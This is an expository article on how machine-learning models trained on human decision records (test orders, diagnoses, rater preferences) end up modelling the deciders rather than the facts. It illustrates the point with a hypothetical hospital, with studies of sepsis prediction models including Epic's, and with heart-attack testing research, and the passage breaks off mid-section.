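# When models trained on human decisions learn the people who decided rather than the facts

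## What a record of human decisions contains

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a function from inputs to labels, using past examples that contain both. In many working datasets, the label is something a person decided or believed, although textbooks usually treat it as a fact, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a borrower defaulted. Hospital files show which tests doctors ordered, a social network's logs show which posts moderators removed, and a chatbot's training data show which of two answers a paid rater preferred. Such a dataset is a decision record. The decider is the person whose judgment it holds, and the underlying fact is what the decider was trying to judge, such as whether an artery is blocked or an answer is correct.

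Fitting a model to a decision record can produce a model of the decider, which predicts what the doctor or rater would do, or a model of the world, which predicts the underlying fact. Their predictions differ only where deciders err, but those differences affect people's lives because institutions use such predictions to guide later decisions. Over 60% of the United States population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools to inform decisions about defendants (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) warned that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so a model can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

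### Four quantities and a thousand patients

Four quantities describe a decision record. X is the recorded features of a case, Z is private information (what the decider saw but the dataset does not contain), D is the decision, and Y is the underlying fact. For yes/no questions, D and Y are 1 for yes and 0 for no, so E[Y|X], the average of Y among cases with features X, is the share of those cases in which the fact holds.

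A hypothetical hospital sees 1,000 patients, 500 with chest pain and 500 with only nausea. In each group, 50 people have a blocked artery. The doctors can order a test that is always correct, and they order it far more often for patients with chest pain.

| | Chest pain | Nausea only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| With a blocked artery | 50 | 50 |
| Tested | 400 | 50 |
| Blockages found | 45 | 15 |
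| Blockages missed | 5 | 35 |

Here X contains only the symptom. D is 1 when the doctors order the test, and Y is 1 when the artery is blocked. Z is whatever the doctors noticed at the bedside but nobody wrote down, such as how ill the patient looked.

### What training on decisions produces

Most training procedures choose the model f that makes some average error as small as possible. If the error is the squared difference between decision and prediction, it splits into two parts:

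E[(D − f(X))²] = E[Var(D|X)] + E[(E[D|X] − f(X))²]

The term with Var measures how much decisions vary among cases with identical recorded features, and it does not depend on f. The other term reaches zero only when f(X) = E[D|X]. Log loss, the usual choice for yes/no labels, gives the same result. If deciders say yes in a share p of the cases at X, the expected loss is −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f), which is smallest at f = p. A flexible model with plenty of data therefore approaches the average decision at each X, and neither calculation involves the underlying fact Y.

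For the average decision to equal the average fact, the deciders' errors must cancel at every X, so that E[D − Y|X] = 0. Cancelling over the whole population is not enough, because too many positive decisions in one group and too few in another would still leave both groups wrong. With yes/no labels one can be more exact. Let α be the share of true cases that deciders miss and β the share of false cases that they wrongly mark as true. Then:

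E[D|X] = (1 − α − β) · E[Y|X] + β

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives this formula for constant error rates, and the formula also holds at each X when the rates vary. The two averages agree only if α · E[Y|X] = β · (1 − E[Y|X]), meaning that misses and false alarms are equally numerous among cases that look alike in the record. This condition is demanding, but a weaker one is often enough in practice. If α and β are constant and add up to less than 1, the model's percentages are off but it still ranks cases in the right order. If the error rates depend on X, the order can be wrong too.

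### The decision as label, gate and input

A decision can enter the training data as the label, as the gate that determines whose outcome anyone records, or as one of the inputs. The hospital's data can supply several training targets, each of which sounds like a reasonable stand-in for "has a blocked artery":

| Training target | Chest pain | Nausea only |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 80% | 10% |
| Diagnosed, with the untested counted as healthy | 9% | 3% |
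| Positive, among the tested only | 11.25% | 30% |
| Truth: blocked artery | 10% | 10% |

A model that predicts "tested" uses the doctors' decision as its label. It predicts 80% for patients with chest pain, whose risk of a blockage is 10%, partly because doctors order a test when a blockage seems likely enough to be worth checking, not only when they are sure of one. The more serious problem is that the model scores chest pain eight times as high as nausea, although the two groups are at equal risk, because it has learned which symptom prompts a test. In the formula above, the difference comes from the doctors' error rates. They fail to test 10% of chest pain patients with blockages and test 79% of those without, compared with 70% and 8% for nausea.

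Using "diagnosed" as the label eliminates false alarms, because every positive is a confirmed blockage, but it still misses patients who have a blockage and were never tested, because they count as negative. Chang and Wiens (2024) study this design in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. The model learns the share of patients tested times the share of positives among them, which is 0.80 × 11.25% = 9% for chest pain and 0.10 × 30% = 3% for nausea. The threefold difference between these predictions comes entirely from how often the doctors tested, and there are seven times as many misses in the nausea group. Chang and Wiens are concerned with social groups. Doctors undertest women for cardiovascular disease, and a model trained on such labels may then recommend fewer tests for women.

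Dropping the untested patients avoids the false negatives but creates selective labels, which are outcomes that exist only for the cases a decider selected. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on selected cases estimates E[Y|X, D=1] instead of E[Y|X]. Here, that is the expected outcome for patients with features X whom a doctor chose to test, rather than for all patients with those features.

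That is why nausea comes out at 30%. If the doctors had chosen 50 nausea patients at random, they would have found about 5 blockages. They found 15, so their private information was good. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, express the effect through Bayes' rule. The odds of disease among the tested equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by a/b, where a is the testing rate among the sick and b is the testing rate among the healthy. Both groups start from odds of 50 to 450. For chest pain, a/b is 0.90/0.79, or about 1.1, which leaves the rate close to 10%. For nausea, it is 0.30/0.078, or about 3.9, which raises the rate from 10% to 30%. The 30% is correct for a nausea patient whom a doctor has decided to test. If the hospital instead runs the model on everyone who walks in, nausea patients will go to the front of the queue, but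 only 10% of them will have blockages.

Selective labels also make it hard to check a model afterwards. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company. When the model and a loan officer disagreed, repayment data could show which was right only if the officer had granted the loan, because a refused loan has no repayment record. The untested nausea patients likewise have no test results to check a model against, and they include 35 of the 40 people whose blockages the doctors missed.

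Finally, a decision can be an input to the model. Suppose the hospital later finds out the truth about all 1,000 patients and trains a model on it, with "tested" as a feature alongside the symptom. The model then predicts 30% for a tested nausea patient and 7.8% for an untested one, and both numbers are right. The decision is informative because it partly reflects Z. But the prediction is available only after the doctor has decided, and it stays right only while doctors keep deciding in the same way. If the hospital began testing everyone, the test order would provide no information.

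### Noise, shared error and private information as data grows

Whether labeling errors average out in a large enough dataset depends on the kind of error.

Noise is inconsistency within or between deciders. When the judgment is a number, such as an estimate of how narrow an artery is, and the errors average zero at each X, noise leaves E[D|X] equal to E[Y|X] and only reduces precision. With yes/no labels, noise can also shift the learned probabilities. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) considers labels that flip at random with probability ρ. The learned probability is then (1 − 2ρ) times the true one, plus ρ, so if 10% of labels flip, a true risk of 10% becomes 18% and a true risk of 20% becomes 26%. The risks stay in the same order, and anyone who knows ρ can undo the shift. Random flips also preserve the expected ordering of candidate models from better to worse, as *Fundamentals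 for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains, so picking the model that disagrees with the fewest labels still works but takes more examples. The gap in expected disagreements between a good and a bad candidate shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ, and the data needed to detect it grow roughly with the inverse square of that factor, to about 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

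Repeated judgments of one case also help. If five doctors read a scan independently and each errs 10% of the time, their majority errs less than 1% of the time. This doesn't correct shared error, where they all make the same mistake. If the hospital's record were a thousand times larger, with the same habits of testing, "diagnosed" would still give 9% and 3%. The statistical uncertainty around the nausea figure would fall from about three quarters of a percentage point to about a fortieth of one, but the figure would still be seven points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating experts' consistent decisions as correct where outcomes are missing, but they acknowledge that the consistency may come from shared misconceptions or biases. Telling whether experts agree because they are right or because they share an error requires a measurement of Y that doesn't depend on their decisions,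 or an assumption that replaces it.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides a real labelling error into parts due to the item, the person and the occasion, such as the labeller being tired. Errors due to the occasion are noise. Errors due to an ambiguous or misleading item tend to be shared across labellers. Errors due to a person's stable leanings fall between these two, because collecting more labels from the same person will not remove them, but collecting labels from more people will, provided that their leanings point in different directions.

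Private information can help when the decision is the label, since a doctor who sees more will often judge better. It causes problems when it influences who gets tested. Z then makes tested and untested patients differ even when their recorded features are identical, and adding more patients of the same sort does not reveal the difference. Schubert and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation where they calculated risk among the tested exactly, with no sampling error. In it, 70% of the positive cases left no sign in the model's input, and testing depended partly on a clinical signal that the model lacked. They then scored untested cases and measured the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. As testing became more targeted, the AUROC fell to 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reweighting the tested cases by X alone did not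 prevent this reversal. Reweighting by the true testing probabilities did, but these include information that a real dataset lacks.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) observe in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* that, without further assumptions, all of the untested patients could have the disease or none of them could. For the nausea group, this puts the true rate anywhere between 3% and 93%. Balachandar and colleagues narrow the range by adding outside knowledge, such as the prevalence of the disease in the population. If the hospital knows that 10% of all its patients have a blockage, then 40 cases remain to be found among the untested, and the rate for the nausea group must lie between 3% and 11%. This much narrower range still does not show that the groups are equal. Getting a single estimate instead of a range requires stronger assumptions.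 *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. The first assumption fails when selection depends on private information, and the second can fail when a rule excludes some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no record would show what they do when released.

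More data can also mean more features. Extra features generally improve predictions of the truth if the label differs from it only by independent noise. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that they can worsen those predictions when the label's errors are systematic. In the paper's simulation of arrests as a stand-in for crime, adding a person's neighbourhood always improved the prediction of arrests, but it worsened the prediction of crime where neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. The same thing happens in the hospital example. Without the symptom, a model of "diagnosed" gives everyone 6%, which is four points too low. With the symptom, it gives 9% and 3%, and its average squared error relative to the truth rises from 16 to 25 squared percentage points.

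### A causal framework for proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used as the training target in place of the underlying fact. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer a way to identify the problems a given proxy brings. They draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, containing the recorded features, the unrecorded features, the decision, the fact of interest (Y*) and its proxy (Y). The recorded features influence both the human decisions and a model's predictions, while the unrecorded features influence only the human decisions.

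The biases that can arise depend on whether the causal diagram has an arrow from the decision to the outcome. Without one, as when annotators rate comments for toxicity, only measurement error applies out of the five listed biases. This is a systematic difference between the fact and its proxy. Four more can arise when the arrow is present. The decision may change the outcome, as when a treatment prevents the event the model is meant to predict. It may also determine whether anyone records the outcome, which is selective labelling. Past deciders may have favoured some groups, so that the record over- or under-represents them. Finally, unrecorded factors may have influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is confounding. The hospital's "positive among the tested" has several of these biases at once.

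Guerdan and colleagues also divide model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the available data stand in for the fact, and in the prediction step, they fit a model to the result. They can test the prediction step on held-out data, but not the measurement step, because those data also lack the fact. A model that gives 9% and 3% would pass any such test of "diagnosed" perfectly. Guerdan and colleagues recommend other checks, including the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare about what concerns would remain if a model predicted the proxy without error.

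The framework leaves out generative models and sequential settings such as reinforcement learning, but the same four quantities appear there. In imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, D is the action, and the expert's reasons for it may lie partly in Z. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, D is a rater's preference between two answers, and the rater may prefer the more persuasive answer to the correct one. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, including what its overseers cannot check. This is hard because a model that outputs what a human observer would believe (a "human simulator") can fit human-labelled answers as well as one that reports its own representation (a "direct translator").

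## Hospital risk scores that read the doctors' orders

A model trained on a true outcome, such as whether a patient died, can still end up modeling the doctors, because their decisions are among its inputs. Real medical records contain many test orders, and many of these, like those in the hypothetical hospital, partly reflect what somebody noticed at the bedside.

### What an order reveals without its result

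Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to test whether having an order for a laboratory test predicted survival three years later, ignoring the test's result. They examined 272 common tests and adjusted for age, sex and race. The presence of an order was associated with survival for 233 of the tests. Patients with the order had higher odds of death for 211 of these and lower odds for the other 22, which included tests typical of routine check-ups.

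The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, shows why. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order a blood test in the middle of the night unless the patient is ill, so the hour of the test is informative even though it doesn't affect the patient's health. The time between tests is informative for a similar reason. Of the patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year. Early morning tests are more common among patients staying in hospital, but adjusting for the setting explained only some of the pattern.

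Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's timing and its result predicted survival. Timing was more accurate for 118 of 174 tests. The models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the comparison does not show that test results are uninformative. But a model with access to the time stamps is likely to use them.

### Predicting deaths from the bill

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examine how well a model can perform using only the doctors' actions. They first divide the medical record into two kinds of data. Clinician-initiated data result from a clinician's decision, and include prescriptions, referrals and orders for non-routine tests. The rest consists of routine orders and direct measurements of the patient. An order to test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases,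 is usually clinician-initiated, but the resulting troponin level is a direct measurement.

Hospital bills are almost entirely a record of what the staff did and used. They contain no test results, vital signs or notes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues assembled 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals and trained neural networks on demographics, admission details and the charges from the first day. The AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a long stay. Published models with access to full medical records had reached 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86. Since guessing scores 0.5, the models trained on charges achieved between 78% and 89% of the full-record models' improvement over guessing. They also had data from a shorter period for each patient. Someone admitted at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour of charges, while the full-record models had 24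 hours of data.

The comparison is limited because the two sets of models used different patients and hospitals. A day's charges also include treatments that doctors chose after seeing test results, so they carry some information about the patient's physiology. The comparison doesn't show that the full-record models ignored the measurements, either. But a high AUROC alone is not evidence that a model adds anything to what the doctors already think. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore treat the results from billing data as a minimum that a model should beat before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

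They also describe how such a model could mislead. Suppose a doctor suspects a condition with a poor prognosis and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still give the patient a high risk score because the doctor ordered the test. Its prediction is unlikely to improve until the doctor's next steps enter the record. If the doctor sees the high score and looks for a reason, those steps will differ from those in the training data, which makes later predictions less reliable.

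### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, so a warning is most valuable before staff have recognised the problem. Epic Systems sells a sepsis warning model as part of its medical record software. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* cites a statement by Epic's chief executive that the software serves 54% of American patients. The first version of the model was a logistic regression, which weights and adds up its inputs, and these included antibiotic orders. It gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 20 minutes.

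Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Earlier evaluations had usually counted all scores up to the time the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the septic cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria) or a lactate test (a high level can mean that tissues are short of oxygen) by then. Kamran and colleagues therefore used an earlier cut-off. They took the highest score before it in each hospitalization and, like the hospital, counted a score of six or more as an alert.

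| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic cases with an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | not given | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The column of septic cases with an alert gives the share of patients the model identified. Some later articles, including *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), mistakenly present the AUROC as that share.

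The 0.87 figure has little bearing on early warning, because it includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 matters more, because it means that before the staff had acted, the model ranked septic patients no better than guessing. Kamran and colleagues connect this with label leakage, in which a model's inputs carry information about the outcome that would be unavailable or already known when someone needs the prediction. For example, an antibiotic order helps predict a sepsis diagnosis because the person who wrote it already suspected an infection.

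### How much of the fall came from having less data

An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. At the first sign of treatment, the typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Any model might do worse with less data, even one that did not use the doctors' suspicions.

Kamran and colleagues examined this in two ways. They first divided the septic cases into five groups by the number of orders on file when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. A shortage of data therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but the analysis cannot show how much, because even patients with many early orders had more by the later cut-off.

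The other check compared the Epic model with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but not orders. With the earlier cut-off, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the simple model never used orders, its fall of 0.09 is a rough estimate of the effect of the earlier cut-off alone. By that estimate, about three fifths of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 came from predicting earlier with less data, and two fifths from its dependence on what clinicians had ordered. The split is only approximate, since the models differed in other ways and nursing scores may reflect the nurses' own suspicions. Kamran and colleagues also attribute the result to both causes.

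Removing the orders eliminates a source of misleading accuracy and shows how hard the original task is. The simple model's 0.51 also shows that removing them does not produce a good early warning.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows. They had reported that patients had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in overall antibiotic use. The 44% figure comes from one study that compared patients before and after the alerts were introduced. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that this study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the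 death rate even if no deaths were prevented. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner. Still, Epic's reply and the Michigan results could both be right. One doctor's suspicion does not immediately prompt the whole ward to act, so an alert that merely repeats it might still bring a nurse or pharmacist to the bedside sooner.

### Diagnoses from after the event

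The orders in the Epic model at least existed when it calculated its scores, but some published models use information that isn't recorded until after the time of prediction. American hospitals assign diagnostic codes to each admission, largely for billing, and finalize them only after the patient has left or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on only these codes, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. A logistic regression predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.976, higher than published models that used much more of the record.

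The codes with the most weight included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A code for brain death is nearly the same as a record of the outcome. A palliative care code records a decision, usually made when the staff no longer expected the patient to recover. One of the other models gave weight to superficial injuries of the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians note such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, though the measure they used does not show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

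Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, despite warnings against this in both databases' documentation. The review cannot be used to estimate how common the mistake is elsewhere. They propose fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only data that the record system had stored by then. This would exclude the brain death code but still allow a properly time-stamped antibiotic order placed ten minutes before the prediction, even though that order reflects a doctor's suspicion.

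### When nobody has ordered a test

Dependence on orders is most dangerous for patients nobody suspects of being ill. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) use the term diagnostic suspicion bias for the problem that many test results exist only because a clinician was already worried. In their training data, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A model can therefore do very well by treating a missing lactate test as a sign of health. They cite a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 whose developers had replaced every missing value with −9,999 because this performed better than the alternatives. This arbitrary number lets a model tell untested patients from tested ones.

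This could lead to what Prasad and colleagues call an awareness deadlock. A doctor does not suspect sepsis and orders no tests. The model gives a low score because there are no tests, and the doctor takes the low score as reassurance and waits longer. The model would then be worse than no model. Prasad and colleagues present this as a theoretical risk and did not observe it in practice, but a review they cite found that none of 107 clinical prediction models had accounted for why data were present or absent.

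They instead predicted sepsis on arrival in the emergency department, using only what staff record for nearly everyone. A model with age, sex and first vital signs reached an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients. A second model added a marker for major chronic illness and three yes/no questions, and reached 0.83. In later patients at four hospitals, the first model scored 0.74 to 0.79 and the second 0.78 to 0.83. These figures are not comparable with the 0.51 of Kamran and colleagues' simple model, because the Michigan study excluded patients who were admitted with sepsis, who are often easier to recognise.

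The improvement also reintroduced a human decision. One of the three questions was whether anyone, such as a referring clinic, had documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived. That is still a clinician's suspicion, but an earlier one that does not depend on the emergency staff having noticed anything.

### The second Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

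Wong and colleagues tested locally tuned versions of the new model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Using predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. At Michigan, one of the four sites, it fell from 0.82 to 0.80, while the first version's AUROC had fallen from 0.62 to 0.47 in the earlier study. The two studies defined sepsis differently, but Wong and colleagues also ran the old model on the same encounters as the new one, and it did worse at every site. At a threshold that caught 60% of septic patients, the new model's typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site, and between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

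Dutta and colleagues applied the Michigan method to 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, where the model ran without showing its scores to anyone. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they discarded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. This result is only weakly reassuring, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, which left few scores to discard. When they discarded scores from after the first lactate order, which does not set that date, the AUROC fell to 0.75. This fall is hard to interpret because precision rose at the same time, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing.

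The definition also creates a larger problem, because both studies used orders for cultures and antibiotics to identify suspected infections under Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out septic patients who were never treated. Those patients are counted as healthy, like the untested patients under the label "diagnosed" in the hypothetical hospital, because the doctors' decisions have moved from the inputs to the label. A score that rises hours before the first order is better than one that rises afterwards, and it could speed up treatment. But it shows only that the model can anticipate the doctors' suspicion, not that it would find patients they never come to suspect.

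Results also depend on whether an evaluation counts patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model on 31,951 hospitalizations without retraining it locally. Taking each patient's highest score, as most studies do, gave an AUROC of 0.86. Checking hour by hour whether the score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours gave 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts experiences. Locally trained versions have done better on similar measures, including 0.84 at Mass General Brigham.

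### Who can use a score that follows the doctors

A score that reflects doctors' suspicions is least useful to the doctor who placed the orders, but it can help people who don't know what that doctor suspects. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that administrators could use one to see how ill the current patients are and plan staff and beds. Patients could use it to see a numerical prognosis. The score can serve these purposes even though its information comes from the doctors, as long as they have already examined the patient and still practise much as they did when the data were collected.

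Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also propose comparing a model of the clinicians with a model of physiology and flagging the patients on whom the two disagree. Suppose a patient has a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs. A model trained on clinicians' actions predicts a low risk based on what the doctor does next, while a model trained to read such scans predicts a high one. Either the second model has misread the image or the doctor has missed something, for instance by mistaking a blockage in an artery for one in an airway. A second look may prevent a misdiagnosis or expose a fault in the model.

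They did not test the proposal, and its value would depend on how the scan-reading model got its labels. If the labels came from radiologists who tend to make the same mistake as the treating doctor, the two models would agree on the patients who most needed a second look. The comparison works best when the model of physiology learns from something the doctors' judgment did not produce, such as a later test or the patient's eventual outcome.

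## Heart attack tests in the emergency room

Removing test orders from a model's inputs doesn't remove doctors' influence from the data if their decisions also determined which patients got a diagnosis. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2017 paper gives the example of a model that predicted strokes among emergency patients. Its leading predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as doctors would expect, but also accidental injuries, abnormal breast findings, colon cancer screening and sinusitis.

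These last four are poor candidates for causes of stroke, but they are good signs that a person goes to the doctor. A stroke enters the record only if the patient has one, seeks care and meets a doctor who recognises it, usually with the help of a scan. The chance of a recorded stroke is therefore a product:

P(recorded) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care | stroke) × P(doctor detects it | stroke, seeks care)

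Any sign that a person is more likely to seek care or get a scan, such as a history of screening, then looks like a risk factor, just as chest pain did under the label "diagnosed" in the hypothetical hospital. The inputs have the same problem, because sinusitis is recorded only for people who saw a doctor about it. A hospital that used the scores to allocate brain scans would favour the people who already get scanned.

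### Training on test results

Heart attacks offer a partial way around this, because catheterization can show definitively whether a coronary artery is blocked. A cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray, and can open one during the same procedure with a stent, a small metal tube. Doctors can also start with a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise and is cheaper but cannot confirm a blockage. Testing too many patients and testing too few both do harm. Catheterization costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, while missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim, according to Obermeyer and Mullainathan's *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*.

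Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of the two tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients were then treated. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their model to predict the test results. A model trained to predict who was tested would have learned how the doctors made that decision.

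The model used 16,405 variables, including age, the main symptom, and diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results from the previous two years. It used nothing recorded after triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient. Unlike the hospital risk scores, it therefore could not infer what a doctor suspected from orders placed during the visit. However, the older diagnoses still reflected earlier doctors' decisions.

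The label also involved some human judgment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent or open-heart surgery, which depended on a cardiologist's decision. They argue that this matters little, because the X-ray either shows a blockage or doesn't, and the cardiologist is not the doctor who ordered the test. If cardiologists did treat too many people, the tests would look more useful than they were, and the study would underestimate over-testing.

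### True risk and the doctor's estimate

The framework separates two reasons why a doctor might test the wrong patients. Let b(X,Z) be the true probability of a blockage given everything the doctor can see, both the recorded features X and the private information Z, and let h(X,Z) be the doctor's estimate of it. A test costs c_T and a stent costs c_S. The test detects a share q of blockages and gives a false positive in a share p of patients without one. Treating a blockage brings a health benefit τ.

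Testing is worthwhile when the expected benefit, b·q·τ, exceeds the cost of the test plus the expected cost of stents, c_T + c_S·(p + b·(q − p)). Solving for b gives the best rule, and the doctor's rule differs from it in two places:

Best rule: test if b(X,Z) > (c_T + p·c_S) / (q·τ − c_S·(q − p))

Doctor's rule: test if h(X,Z) > (c_T − ν + p·c_S) / (q·τ − c_S·(q − p))

Here ν is whatever the doctor gains from the test itself, such as a fee. If the doctor's estimates are right and ν is the only distortion, the threshold is too low. The doctor then tests too many low-risk patients but never passes over a patient who needs a test. If the doctor tests some patients needlessly and also passes over others who need a test, h must differ from b. In a model trained on these decisions, a fee mostly inflates the predicted rate of testing, whereas wrong estimates can put the patients in the wrong order.

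Nobody can compute b or h from the records, because Z is missing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, and judged the doctors by those patients' outcomes. A group is over-tested if doctors test it and find too few blockages. It is under-tested if doctors leave it untested and too many of its members later have heart problems, provided that those patients could have benefited from treatment. An inaccurate model might fail to pick out some of these groups, but it could not make a properly tested group look over-tested or under-tested, because the evidence of error comes from the outcomes.

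### Over-testing

Mullainathan and Obermeyer took patients who were not in the model's training data and divided them by predicted risk into five groups with equal numbers of tests.

| Predicted risk | Tests leading to treatment | Cost per life year saved | Visits with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
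| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Testing cost $89,714 per life year on average, well below the common American threshold of $150,000, but 62% of the tests exceeded that threshold.

Every patient in the calculation had a test, so missing outcomes do not weaken this finding. The doctors' private information cannot explain it either. If they had noticed something worrying about the patients in the lowest group, they would have found blockages in more than 1.1% of them. The dollar figures depend on the assumption that treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%. Varying this between 20% and 30% moves the overall average between about $74,000 and $114,000, but the figure for the lowest group stays above $1 million.

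Some of the waste also comes from the choice of test. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021), stress tests cost about $465,000 per life year even in the highest-risk group, compared with about $40,000 for catheterization.

### Why filling in the missing results fails

The table's last column suggests that doctors also test too little, since they tested after only 38% of visits in the highest-risk group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer ran the model on the untested patients and counted its predicted positives as missed heart attacks, to show what goes wrong with this method. Doctors had found 255 blockages in the held-out data, and the model predicted 2,797 more among the untested. If those predictions were all correct, doctors at one of the country's best hospitals would have missed 91.6% of heart attacks.

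The model had learned only from patients whom doctors chose to test, the same problem that inflated the risk for nausea in the hypothetical hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer demonstrated the effect with the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the doctors had and the model lacked. They could recover it for 29% of patients. The doctors were using the ECG well. Among patients with the same predicted risk, one warning sign on the ECG, called ST elevation, made a test 7 percentage points more likely and a positive result 25 points more likely.

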